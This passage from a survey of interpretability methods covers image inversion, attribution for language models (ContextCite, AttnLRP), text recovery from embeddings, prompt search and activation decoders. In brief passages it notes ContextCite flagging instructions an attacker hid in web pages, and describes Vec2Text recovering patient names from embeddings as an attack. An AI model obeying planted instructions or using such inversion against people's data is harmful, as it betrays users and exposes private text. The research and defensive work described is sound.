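The search does much better than HOGgle when error is measured on codes, but slightly worse when it is measured on pixels. Comparing the 8.5% code error for AlexNet's last layer with another method's pixel error for the same layer would therefore not show which method recovers more.

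### Information that the network doesn't use

A successful inversion shows that a layer's code contains certain information, but later layers may not use it. Suppose a code has two numbers, a for the amount of fur and b for the brightness of the background, and the score for "dog" is 2a + 0·b. An inverter can recover the brightness exactly, even though changing b never changes the score. Conversely, if the code contains no information about the background, layers that receive only this code can't use it. This absence is hard to prove, though, because an inversion may fail only because the inverter was weak.

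AlexNet's top prediction, for example, depends only on which class score is highest. Dosovitskiy and Brox reconstructed images from the scores, once with the five highest set to zero and once with all the others set to zero. They found that most of the information about the image was in the scores outside the top five, which don't decide the label.

In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) added noise to the codes of 64 photographs before inverting them. They measured change as one minus the correlation, so 0 means an identical pattern and 1 an unrelated one. In the lower and middle layers of VGG-19, they could change the code by 0.7 and still recover an image within 0.1 of the original. They conclude that a large region of possible codes represents the same image, and propose defining a representation by what can be recovered from it instead of by what caused it. This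 is a reasonable definition of information content, but a good reconstruction doesn't show that the network would still produce the right label, because its later layers receive the noisy code, not the reconstructed image.

To find out whether the network uses a feature, the researcher has to change the activations and watch the output. *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (Shu, 2026) separates this test from the reconstruction of the image. The method passes a signal back from selected activations, layer by layer, and applies corrections fitted in advance to turn it into an estimate of the activations below. A separate experiment intervenes on groups of internal features and measures how far the network's preference for its predicted class falls. In all 48 combinations of network, layer and group size, the groups ranked as most favourable to the prediction had a larger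 effect than random groups. This supports the ranking, but it doesn't test whether the pictures describe the features correctly.

Shu's pictures also depend on more than the code, because the backward signal passes through the network in the state set by the photograph. When Shu substitutes the state from another photograph, the picture changes to match. The method is closer here to the deconvnet, which needs the positions of the pooling maxima, than to the search or the trained inverters. Mahendran and Vedaldi distinguish the deconvnet from inversion by purpose. The deconvnet is meant to show how the network obtained an output, and inversion is meant to show what information the output preserves. An outline in a deconvnet picture may come from the stored positions, whereas an outline in an inversion must come from the code or the prior.

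### Inverters with stronger priors

Smoothness penalties produce scrambled parts, and averaging produces blur. Long and colleagues (2014) avoided both with patch replacement, filling the picture with nearest-neighbour patches from real photographs. Each patch is sharp, but it may show fur or feathers that the original didn't have, and the quality of the match depends on the collection of photographs.

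Some recent inverters still predict an average. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) trained one on 115,000 photographs to compare SigLIP and SigLIP2, two families of vision transformers that learn from images and their captions. SigLIP2 is also trained to write captions and predict hidden parts of an image, among other tasks. Its codes gave significantly better reconstructions at all four image sizes tested. Allakhverdov and colleagues attribute this to the additional tasks, which is plausible, although the two families also learned from different selections of the same data source. The researchers scored each reconstruction by comparing its code with the original image's code in two encoders, one of which was SigLIP2.

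They also used the inverter to study how the code stores colour. They paired ordinary photographs with copies in which red and blue were swapped, and calculated a single matrix that turns the code of one image in a pair into the code of the other. Applying this matrix at every position of a new image's code swapped red and blue in the reconstruction. Since the inverter's weights stay the same, the change in the reconstruction must come from the change in the code.

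Diffusion models produce sharp images instead of averages. They learn from a large collection of pictures how to turn noise into an image step by step. Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025), in *FeatInv*, added a trainable part to an existing diffusion model and kept the rest fixed, so that a classifier's last feature map guides the result. Training took 45 to 60 hours per classifier on two graphics cards, and another layer would need its own training. Generating 10,000 pictures took about 12 hours on one card, or roughly 4 seconds each, which is much slower than earlier trained inverters.

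For ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, and SwinV2, a vision transformer, the pictures closely resemble the photographs in layout, colour and detail. For ResNet-50, the content and layout mostly match, but colours and textures are less accurate. Neukirch and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the codes of the picture and the photograph, and how often the classifier's top prediction was the same for both. For comparison, they gave the original diffusion model only the name of the class and its broader category, and recorded how often the classifier classified the resulting picture correctly.

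| Classifier | Similarity of codes | Same first guess, from the feature map | Named class recognised, from the name alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.40 | 63% | 68% |
| ConvNeXt | 0.61 | 76% | 71% |
| SwinV2 | 0.57 | 81% | 72% |

The last two columns are close, and for ResNet-50 the name alone did better. A matching label is therefore weak evidence that the inverter has recovered anything beyond the class. The similarity of the codes is more informative because it compares the two images position by position.

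A realistic reconstruction can be misleading, because the diffusion model produces a convincing photograph even when the code contains little information about the original image. When the feature map was averaged over all positions before inversion, the similarity for SwinV2 fell from 0.57 to 0.14, and the first guess matched only 23% of the time. By a standard measure of realism, the pictures were still about as good as those made from class names.

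### Separating recovered from invented detail

Checking the code of the finished picture doesn't solve this problem, because an invented detail can be compatible with the code. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) demonstrates this with a network that reconstructs handwritten digits from low-resolution images and was trained without the digits 1, 3 and 4. Some of its results are clearly wrong, yet reducing their resolution gives back the input, apart from noise. The proposed test is to run the network again on noisy, low-resolution versions of its own output and measure how far apart the compatible results are. The largest distance was much greater when the network had invented a digit. A large distance can warn the user that the input leaves room for invented details, but only if the distance measure registers the kind of error that matters.

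Research on reconstructing what people see from brain scans has faced the same difficulty. These systems predict an image's code from brain activity and pass it to a generative model. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024) tested the generators alone by giving them the images' true codes. They still failed to recover the images and produced plausible substitutes. This is a useful control, because a generator that fails with the true code can't do better with one estimated from a scan. The paper interprets the results of text-guided systems as mostly a combination of classification and hallucination.

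*Seeing Without Seeing* (2026) describes how evaluations can hide the failure. If the training images fall into a few clusters, the predicted codes collapse towards typical examples, which the generator turns into polished pictures. The system then scores highly when the test set has the same categories and the raters reward polish. The class names in Neukirch and colleagues' comparison show that the same could happen with an image classifier.

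The user can learn more by generating several pictures from one code with different random seeds. If a dog's collar is red in one and blue in another, the code doesn't determine its colour. If the collar is red every time, the colour may come from the code, or the generator may have learned that collars are usually red. To find out which, the user can recolour the collar in the photograph, as Dosovitskiy and Brox did with the apple, and invert the new code. If the reconstructed collar changes colour too, the code carries that information. If it stays red, the code may still carry some information about the colour, because a strong prior can override a weak signal.

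Neukirch and colleagues directly reduce one concept in a ConvNeXt feature map to a quarter of its strength, generate pictures from the original and altered maps with the same seeds, and take the median difference over five pairs. In photographs of indigo buntings, the three concepts they examined corresponded to the sky, the bird's head and breast, and the branches. Using the same seed removes most of the random variation, but the altered map may be unlike any the inverter was trained on. Neukirch and colleagues suspect this is why strengthening a concept worked less well than weakening it.

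Onoo and colleagues search for an image that matches the code without using a pretrained generator. They restrict the search with Deep Image Prior, which uses the structure of an untrained network to suppress fine noise. Because this network has not been trained on images, it can't fill in a typical dog, for example, where the code is vague. Its structure still favours some images over others, so they repeated the experiment without Deep Image Prior and report that their findings held.

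## The three families applied to language models

A language model takes text instead of pixels, but a user can still alter its input, send a signal back from its output, or look for an input that produces a given activation. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a list of numbers called an embedding. In every layer of a transformer, attention updates the list at each position with a weighted average of information from that position and the ones before it, and a small network then processes the result to give the position's hidden state. From the final layer's hidden state at the last position, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. To write a reply, the model appends one token to the text and repeats the calculation.

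The logit of one token corresponds to the class score of an image classifier. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For a 20-token reply in which each token has probability 0.9, it is about 0.12. When the reply is already known, one forward pass over the prompt and reply gives all 20 probabilities.

### Removing passages from the context

Users often give a model a long document and ask a question about it. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, find out which parts of the document led to the answer. The method has four steps:

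1. Split the document into sources, usually sentences, and delete each one with a probability of one half.
2. Run the model on what remains, together with the question and the original answer, and record the probability p of that answer.
3. Convert p to log(p/(1 − p)), and repeat the first two steps n times with new random deletions.
4. Fit a linear model to the results. Its weights are the scores of the sentences.

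The conversion in step 3 helps because a probability can't rise above 1, however much evidence the document contains. On the new scale, going from a probability of 0.5 to 0.9 adds 2.2 and going from 0.9 to 0.99 adds another 2.4, so it makes more sense to add up the effects of several sentences.

The procedure resembles LIME with sentences as segments, but it gives every shortened document the same weight. It also needs no fill colour, because the user can delete text. However, deletion can have side effects, such as leaving "she" in one sentence after removing the sentence that named the woman.

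In one example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, the document had 98 sentences and the fit used only 32 shortened versions. Ordinary least squares can't determine 98 weights from 32 results. ContextCite instead uses LASSO, which minimises

Σᵢ (yᵢ − b − w·vᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

where yᵢ is the converted probability, vᵢ lists the sentences present as ones and the deleted ones as zeros, and b is a constant. The second term penalises every weight that differs from zero, so most weights become exactly zero. This suits the problem because few sentences usually matter. In a summarisation dataset and a question-answering dataset, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that only a small number of sentences changed the probability of a statement by a factor of two or more.

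The ContextCite paper tested the scores on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, using Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. One test removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured the fall in the answer's log-probability. The other deleted new random sets of sentences, added up the scores of those that remained, and compared the ranking of these sums with the ranking of the answer's actual probabilities. With 32 passes, ContextCite matched or beat deleting one sentence at a time, attention weights, gradients and similarity of meaning, and its rankings agreed well with the actual ones. Using up to 256 passes improved it further. Attention weights did almost as well on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini.

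ContextCite is fitted to the effects of deletions, and both tests measure those effects, so its lead over attention weights and similarity is unsurprising. The comparison with deleting one sentence at a time is more informative. That baseline always finds the single sentence with the largest effect, but it misses repeated evidence. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and the converted probability is 4 if either is present and 0 if both are missing. Deleting only one of them leaves the value at 4. Across random deletions, the average is 4 when the first sentence is present and 2 when it is absent, so a linear fit without a penalty gives each sentence a weight of 2.

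The fit still predicts the wrong values, giving 5, 3 and 1 when two, one and no sentences are present, instead of 4, 4 and 0. The weights show that both sentences matter, but not that either could replace the other. Interaction methods such as SPEX and ProxySPEX can show this redundancy.

A sentence that led to a statement does not always support it, since the model may have misread the sentence. ContextCite can therefore find the source of an error, whereas a system that looks for supporting citations might find nothing. ContextCite can also detect instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page. In tests with two types of attack, the hidden instruction got the highest score more than 95% of the time.

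The scores are harder to interpret for later sentences of a long answer. To explain a later sentence, Cohen-Wang and colleagues keep the earlier part of the answer in place while they delete parts of the document. If the first sentence of the answer repeats a date from the document, the model can copy the date from that sentence into the second. Deleting the part of the document that contains the date may then have little effect on the second sentence, even though the date originally came from the document.

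### When a service returns only text

ContextCite requires the model's probability for an answer that the user supplies. If a service returns text without probabilities, the user can send each shortened document several times and count how often the model gives that answer. This works for short answers such as a name or "yes". With 20 repetitions per document, the standard error is at most √(0.25/20), or about 0.11, and 32 shortened documents require 640 replies. A frequency of 0 or 1 has no finite log-odds, so the user has to fit the frequencies directly or add 0.5 to the counts of both matching and non-matching replies.

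A model rarely repeats a long answer word for word. A second model can check whether two answers mean the same thing, but the scores then also depend on that model. Running ContextCite on an open model with the same document and question takes far fewer runs, but it explains the open model's answer, and the commercial model may have used different sentences from the document.

### Relevance rules for attention

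*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) extends layer-wise relevance propagation to transformers. It keeps the epsilon rule for linear layers and passes relevance unchanged through activation functions such as GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, but it needs new rules for attention and normalisation.

Attention first uses softmax to turn scores xᵢ into weights sᵢ that add up to 1. If Rᵢ is the relevance of weight i, the score behind it gets

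xᵢ · (Rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ)

With scores of 1 and −1, the softmax weights are 0.88 and 0.12. Suppose the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has none. The first score gets 1 · (1 − 0.88) = 0.12, and the second gets −1 · (0 − 0.12) = 0.12. The second share is positive because a low score for one token leaves more weight for the other. The shares add up to 0.24, and the remaining 0.76 goes to a constant. Achtibat and colleagues justify this constant by noting that softmax gives equal positive weights even when every score is zero.

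Next, attention multiplies each weight by a value from its token and adds up the products. The rule divides the relevance among the products in proportion to their size, then splits each share equally between the weight and the value. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and values of 4 and 8, the products are 3 and 2. If the sum has a relevance of 5, the first weight and value get 1.5 each, and the second pair get 1 each. Multiplying the gradient by the input would give each factor the full share, doubling the total relevance.

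The equal split is also the Shapley value of a product, since the product is zero if either factor is zero. With three factors a, b and c, the Shapley value gives each a third. But if the software first multiplies b by c and then multiplies the result by a, splitting equally at each step gives a half to a and a quarter each to b and c. The relevance can therefore depend on how a programmer wrote the calculation, even when the output is the same.

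Normalisation divides all the numbers in a hidden state by a measure of their overall size. Doubling every number leaves the result almost unchanged, so multiplying the gradient by the input would give shares that add up to nearly zero. A constant term would then absorb more than 99% of the relevance. AttnLRP treats the divisor as fixed and passes the relevance through unchanged. The user then adds up the relevance values within each token's embedding to get one number per token.

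### Accuracy, time and memory

Achtibat and colleagues compared AttnLRP with other methods on several models. For LLaMa 2-7b, they set token embeddings to zero, once starting with the most relevant token and once with the least relevant, and measured the area between the two curves of the output score, where a larger area is better. For two other models, they measured how often the token rated most relevant lay inside the correct answer in a passage.

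| Method | Film reviews, LLaMa 2-7b | Wikipedia, LLaMa 2-7b | Answer found, Mixtral 8x7b | Answer found, Flan-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.01 | −0.07 | 3% | 3% |
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 56% | 60% |
| AtMan | −0.20 | 3.31 | 86% | 88% |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 1.61 | 9.79 | 91% | 94% |
| Earlier relevance rules | 1.72 | 7.85 | 50% | 91% |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 96% | 94% |

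AtMan, the ablation method here, suppresses the attention to one token at a time and measures the change in the output. Kernel SHAP would have taken too much computation on these models. AttnLRP had the best or joint best result in every column, but AtMan's positive scores overlapped better with the correct answer on Mixtral, at 0.83 against 0.72. The last two columns also assume that a model relies only on the words of the answer, which Achtibat and colleagues admit is not entirely accurate.

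The new rules account for much of the gain. On Mixtral, which has many nonlinear parts, replacing the earlier rules with the new ones in the attention layers raised the accuracy from 50% to 70%. Using the new rules in the layers that multiply two signals brought it to 78%, and using them in the layers that choose between subnetworks brought it to 96%.

For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, deleting each token in turn takes 1,000 forward passes, plus one for the complete prompt. AttnLRP takes one forward and one backward pass, or about 500 times less computation. Deleting a token doesn't change the hidden states before it, because each state depends only on the current and earlier tokens. The user can store those states and recompute only the later ones, which saves about half the work on average. Deleting whole sentences instead of single tokens takes fewer passes. ContextCite uses 32, only 16 times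 as many as AttnLRP's 2.

Ablation needs much less memory than methods that use a backward pass, which requires activations from every layer. Checkpointing stores activations from only some layers and recomputes the rest, so memory grows with the square root of the number of layers, but it requires a second forward pass. Even so, AttnLRP exceeded the test machine's 160 GB of graphics memory on LLaMa 2-70b, while ablation could handle the model with 4,096 tokens. Ablation also needs only the model's output, except in AtMan, which needs access to the model's internals to change attention.

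AttnLRP also gives every neuron a relevance score in the same backward pass, according to the documentation of LXT, its software library. For the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", the small model Phi-1.5 predicted "Arctic", and the relevance scores identified a neuron that responds to sentences about cold. When Achtibat and colleagues switched this neuron off and strongly amplified a neuron for sweets, the continuation changed to a candy store. This confirms that the sweets neuron can influence the text, but because they changed both neurons at once, it is weaker evidence that the cold neuron was responsible for "Arctic".

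### Later work on relevance

Later papers have mostly extended or questioned these rules. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* notes that early transformer versions used relevance rules only inside attention and left out the small networks between attention layers. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) works on the graph of elementary operations that the software records during the forward pass, so new kinds of layers don't need their own rules. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies the attention rules to forecasting models and averages the absolute relevance over many inputs, which gives one score per variable for the whole model.

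A token's relevance can differ from the effect of deleting it. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) is about this difference. In the example with weights 0.75 and 0.25, the second product contributes 2 to the output of 5. If the user deletes the second token, however, softmax gives the first token a weight of 1, and the output falls only to 4. The results differ because relevance divides the output of the original calculation, whereas deletion changes the attention weights.

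### Recovering text from an embedding

Search systems often store an embedding of a whole passage, a single list of numbers that represents its meaning. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) investigates how much of the passage someone could recover from its embedding. The paper's method, Vec2Text, doesn't need the embedding model's weights or gradients, but the user must be able to embed new texts with it.

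A first network predicts the passage from its embedding. The user embeds this prediction and gives a second network the predicted text, its embedding, the target embedding and the difference between the two embeddings. The second network outputs a corrected text. This correction repeats up to 50 times. At each step, a beam search can keep several candidates whose embeddings are closest to the target.

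| Embedding model and average length | First guess | One correction | 50 corrections | 50 corrections with beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR, 32 tokens | 0% | 0% | 40.6% | 92.0% |
| OpenAI's ada-002, 32 tokens | 0% | 5.2% | 14.8% | 60.9% |
| OpenAI's ada-002, 81 tokens | 0.6% | 1.4% | 3.4% | 8.0% |

The figures are the share of passages recovered word for word. Exact recovery drops sharply as passages get longer, but most of the recovered words are still correct. At 81 tokens, the overlap between the recovered and true words was still 84% on a score that penalizes both missing and added words. Training for the GTR model used 5 million passages, and the slowest network took about two days to train on four graphics cards.

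Vec2Text's first guess resembles the output of Dosovitskiy and Brox's trained image inverter, but a text inverter has to output specific words, so its uncertainty appears as plausible mistakes instead of blur. For example, Vec2Text recovered the surname "Arntson" in one clinical note as "Arpson". The correction loop can detect such an error by embedding the recovered text and comparing that embedding with the target. On 32-token notes with invented patient names, Vec2Text recovered 89% of the full names but only 26% of the notes exactly.

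Adding a little random noise to the embeddings was an effective defence against this version of the attack. At one noise level, search quality fell by about 2%, while a score for matching word sequences fell to 13% of its original value. But an attacker who expects the noise could train the inverter on noisy embeddings, and this result doesn't show that the defence would hold in that case. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) is a reproducibility study of this work, and *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) builds on its code to attack commercial embedding models.

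### Are hidden states unique?

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that two different prompts almost never lead to exactly the same final hidden state in a transformer whose tokens cannot draw on later ones. The proof assumes a finite vocabulary and prompt length, initial weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution, and training by a finite number of gradient steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Every function in the model must also be real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around each point, which allows GELU but rules out ReLU.

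In their proof, Nikolaou and colleagues take two prompts and treat the squared distance between their final states as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. They rule out the first case by constructing one choice of weights that gives the two prompts different final states. For example, if a model had a single weight θ and gave states of 2θ and θ² for two prompts, the states would be equal only at θ = 0 and θ = 2, and a random draw from a continuous distribution has zero probability of being either value. Training doesn't change this, because almost every gradient step can stretch or bend a region of weights but can't flatten it into a set without volume.

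The theorem doesn't account for the limited precision with which computers store numbers. GPT-2 Small has a final state of 768 numbers. If each takes 16 bits, there are at most 2^12,288 different states, but its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 2^15,992 prompts of 1,024 tokens, so some prompts must share a state. Nearly all of these would be gibberish, and Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions when they compared 100,000 prompts from text and code, or about 5 billion pairs, on each of six models. They also found none after reducing the precision of some models' weights to 4 or 8 bits. Limited precision therefore means the states are not strictly "lossless", but it matters less in ordinary use.

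*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) also points out that many parts of a transformer can turn different lists of numbers into the same result, so the model isn't invertible for arbitrary numerical inputs. The prompt is recoverable only because the input is restricted to actual tokens. An image search allows almost any combination of pixel values, which helps explain why Mahendran and Vedaldi could match a code with an unrecognisable picture.

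The recovery algorithm, SIPIT, works from left to right. The hidden state at a position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so once the earlier tokens are known, SIPIT can try candidates for the next one until the model produces the observed state. It uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's hidden states in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order also recovered every token, but took 3,890 seconds.

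The method also recovered all 50 test prompts of 10 tokens exactly for the larger model Llama-3.1-8B, with its weights reduced to 4 bits. It tried about 0.21% of the 128,255-token vocabulary at each position, or about 2,700 candidates per prompt, which took 549 seconds. No image method in the earlier sections achieved exact recovery, but this method requires the model's weights and the hidden states of one layer at every position. Nikolaou and colleagues leave open how to recover a prompt efficiently from the last state alone, even though, by their theorem, that state identifies the prompt.

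They also argue that when an attempt to read information from a state fails, the information is still there. This is true in the sense of the theorem, but under the theorem two states count as different even if they differ only in a distant decimal place. As with image inversion, recovering a word doesn't show that later layers use it.

### Searching for a prompt that excites a unit

Activation maximisation is harder with text than with images because a token cannot be adjusted slightly, as a pixel's brightness can, and must be replaced with another token. Optimising the embeddings as continuous values and then choosing the nearest tokens often produces a prompt that barely activates the unit.

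The gradient can also be a poor guide to such a large change. Suppose three tokens have one-number embeddings of 1, 4 and 9, and a unit's activation is x(10 − x). At the first token, the activation is 9 and the gradient is 8. The gradient therefore predicts a rise of 24 from the first token to the second and 64 from the first to the third, but the actual changes are 15 and 0.

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, use the gradient only to select candidates and then run the model to test them. They maximise

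f(t) − λ · H(t)

where f is the unit's activation for prompt t and H the average cross-entropy, which is high when a language model finds the text improbable. This penalty plays the role of an image prior. Because nobody knows in advance which λ gives a readable result, the search improves eight prompts at once, each for a different λ.

At each of 300 steps, the search makes 32 variants of each of 8 prompts by replacing one token with one of 512 candidates chosen using the gradient, then keeps the best prompt for each λ. Testing the variants takes 300 × 8 × 32 = 76,800 forward passes, and computing the gradients takes 2,400 backward passes. This is far more than the 600 or so passes needed for an image, although each pass covers only 12 tokens. The search also has to start again for every unit. A single scan of a text collection can find the strongest activations for many units, so scanning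 is the better choice for a survey of thousands of units.

Thompson and colleagues also searched for prompts that would make Pythia-12B predict "dog", excluding any that contained the word. The table gives the lead of "dog" over the next best token and the perplexity, which is e^H.

| Lead of "dog" | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| −1.58 | 72 |
| 0.97 | 91 |
| 3.24 | 208 |
| 4.62 | 18,840 |

The second prompt in the table reads "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your". For comparison, 12-token stretches of the training text have an average cross-entropy of 3.7, or a perplexity of about 40. The prompt with the largest lead is mostly symbols and fragments, so, as with MACO's pictures, the most readable result isn't the one that activates the unit most.

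One neuron in layer 10 responded to "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo". The search also found the misspelling "exmaple" and combinations such as "ie for example", which a scan of ordinary text could easily miss. These prompts suggest that the neuron adds up evidence from several phrases. However, other kinds of text also produced activations of up to about 5, so the "example" label fits only the neuron's strongest responses. The highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2 across 60 runs with different starting points, so a user who ran the search once might have missed the pattern.

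### Decoders that describe activations

A more recent approach turns an activation into a description instead of an input. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) train a copy of a language model to answer questions about the original's activations. The user inserts the activations where token embeddings would normally go and asks a question in ordinary language. *Activation Oracles* reports that these models match or exceed the best existing interpretability methods on tests of finding hidden behaviour in models.

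An oracle's failure to mention a concept is only weak evidence that the concept is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between concepts that are present in an activation and concepts that the oracle can put into words. Answers can also be too vague to be useful. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. It also describes a method that reduces invented content by sampling several answers and keeping only those that agree often enough.

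Oracles learn from questions with known answers, and such answers are scarce for a model's internal states. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by training two models together. A verbaliser turns an activation h into a text z, and a reconstructor turns z back into an activation. Both learn to reduce the squared distance between h and the reconstruction. The measure of success is

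1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction) / (mean squared error of always guessing the average activation)

The reconstruction captured about 30 to 40% of the variation after the models had learned from written summaries, and 60 to 80% after joint training, which still leaves at least a fifth missing.

The descriptions have led to findings that the researchers could confirm in other ways. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. In another test, the researchers took the description of an activation from a half-finished poem and changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout. They reconstructed an activation from each version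 of the description and added the difference to the original activation. The rhyme changed to match about half the time.

But the descriptions also contain false claims about the prompt. For a text about a historical dynasty, for example, one might name a king whom the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. The training objective may explain this pattern, since it penalises a wrong name only slightly if the reconstructor can rebuild most of the activation from the theme alone. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* points out that even an implausible description, such as one about dogs for a baking recipe, can't be assumed false, because the model's internal computation might involve dogs in some way.

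### Where the old division fits

The 2016 division still describes most of these methods well. ContextCite modifies the input and needs only the model's scores, while AttnLRP sends a signal back through the model and needs white-box access. Text inversion corresponds to code inversion, and prompt search corresponds to activation maximisation.

Methods that alter a language model's internal state have no obvious place in the three families. AtMan works like occlusion, but it changes attention instead of the prompt. Switching off a neuron or adding a direction to an activation also tests what the model uses without changing the input.

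Verbalising decoders also fit the three families poorly. Like an image inverter, they start from an activation, but they produce a description of it rather than an input that reproduces it. A user can check a reconstructed photograph by running it through the original classifier and comparing the resulting activation with the original. But if a user gave the original language model the description "a poem about a rabbit", its hidden state would reflect reading a description rather than writing the poem. Checking a description therefore depends on a reconstructor trained together with the verbaliser, and the two could learn to use wording that means something else to a human reader.

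A description is therefore most useful as a hypothesis to test by changing the input. One prompt that had produced a Russian reply contained the word "vodka", an obvious possible cue, but the descriptions mentioned Russian before that word appeared. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

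## Cost, detail and access compared

The table compares the image methods on one 224 by 224 pixel picture. It counts a backward pass as one forward pass and leaves out training any second network.

| Method | Passes | Resolution | Shows | Concerns | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, 32-pixel square, step of 8 | 625 | 25 by 25 positions, blurred by the square | Location | One image | Scores |
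| RISE | 4,000 to 8,000 | Cells about 37 pixels wide, shifted at random | Location | One image | Scores |
| Learned mask, 300 steps | About 600 | 28 by 28 grid, smoothed | Location | One image | White-box |
| Gradient, deconvnet, guided backpropagation, relevance propagation | About 2 | Every pixel | Location | One image | White-box |
| Class activation map | About 1 | 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 grid | Location | One image | Last feature maps and final weights |
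| Grad-CAM | At most 2 | 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 grid | Location | One image | Last feature maps and their gradients |
| Activation maximisation, T steps | About 2T | Every pixel | Content | The unit in general | White-box |
| Code inversion by search, T steps | About 2T | Every pixel | Content | One image | White-box |
| Trained inverter | 1 of the classifier, 1 of the inverter | Every pixel, often blurred | Content | One image | One layer's code, training photographs |

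The square takes one pass for each of its 25 × 25 positions, and RISE takes one for each mask. An optimiser repeats the two passes of a gradient map at every step. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) synthesises images to excite a chosen region in a model of brain activity, using 2,500 steps, or about 5,000 passes.

The trained inverter's figure of about 2 passes per image excludes training. Dosovitskiy and Brox went through the 1.3 million ImageNet photographs at least 15 times for each inverter. If the inverter is about as large as the classifier, each example takes roughly four passes: one through the classifier, one forward and one backward through the inverter, and one to compute the inverter's weight gradients. Going through the photographs 15 times therefore takes about 78 million passes. A search takes about 700 passes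 per image, so training an inverter saves computation only after about 112,000 images from the same layer.

The resolution of a synthesised image can differ from that of the network's input. *VITAL* (2025) compares MACO pictures of 224 by 224 and 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and reports that people could read the larger ones more easily. MACO can make the larger pictures because it passes random crops to the network.

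### Why score access takes more passes

A forward pass returns one score per class, whereas a backward pass returns a gradient with one number for each of the 150,528 values in the image. A user who can see only the scores could estimate the same gradient by changing each value slightly and running the network again, but this would take 150,529 passes instead of 2. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that some attacks on AI systems similarly use many queries to estimate gradients that white-box access would provide directly.

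The backward methods take the least computation per image but usually need the most access. Most input modification methods need only scores, though they take hundreds or thousands of passes. Occlusion and RISE keep the number of passes manageable by testing regions instead of single values. Activation maximisation is the only method in the table that shows content without an example image. In practice it needs white-box access, because estimating its gradient from scores over 300 steps would take about 45 million passes.

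Learned masks are an exception to this pattern because they need gradients, and trained inverters are another because they don't. More access to the network doesn't always give more detail, since class activation maps and Grad-CAM maps can be coarser than an occlusion map.

VisualBackProp, which Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016) developed to check steering networks for self-driving cars, works backwards through the network without gradients. It averages the feature maps of each layer, enlarges the deepest average to the size of the one before it, multiplies the two, and repeats this until it reaches the pixels. On a GTX 970M graphics card it took 2.0 milliseconds per image after the forward pass, compared with 24.6 for relevance propagation. It doesn't use any output unit, so in a classifier the map would be the same for every class. This matters less for a steering network with a single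 output.

According to *Sparks of Explainability*, MACO reuses the gradients from its search to mark which parts of the synthesised picture matter for the unit's activation. These marks apply only to the synthesised picture, so the user still needs an attribution map to find the corresponding evidence in a photograph.

### Measured run times

The number of passes predicts run time well only when the network, the hardware and the number of images processed together stay the same. The next table compares measurements from four sources, which used different set-ups:

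- *Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution for Diverse Modalities and Models* (2024) timed a ResNet-50 on batches of 128 images.
- Nishankar and colleagues averaged times over eight networks and 1,000 images on one Nvidia graphics card. They don't report the batch size, the number of masks or the occlusion step.
- *Extremal Contours* (2025) averaged over ten images on an RTX 3090 card.
- *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) ran VGG-16 on an RTX 3090 with the largest batch that each method allowed.

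| Method | Set-up | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | ResNet-50, batch of 128 | 0.5 ms |
| Gradient times input | Eight networks | 22 ms |
| Grad-CAM | ResNet-50, batch of 128 | 0.7 ms |
| Grad-CAM | Eight networks | 27 ms |
| Integrated gradients | RTX 3090, ten images | 99 ms |
| Integrated gradients | Eight networks | 480 ms |
| RISE | Eight networks | 670 ms |
| RISE | RTX 3090, VGG-16 | 6,340 ms |
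| Occlusion | Eight networks | 11,011 ms |
| Smooth learned mask | RTX 3090, ten images | 6,080 ms |
| Learned mask listed as "EP" | RTX 3090, VGG-16 | 33,500 ms |

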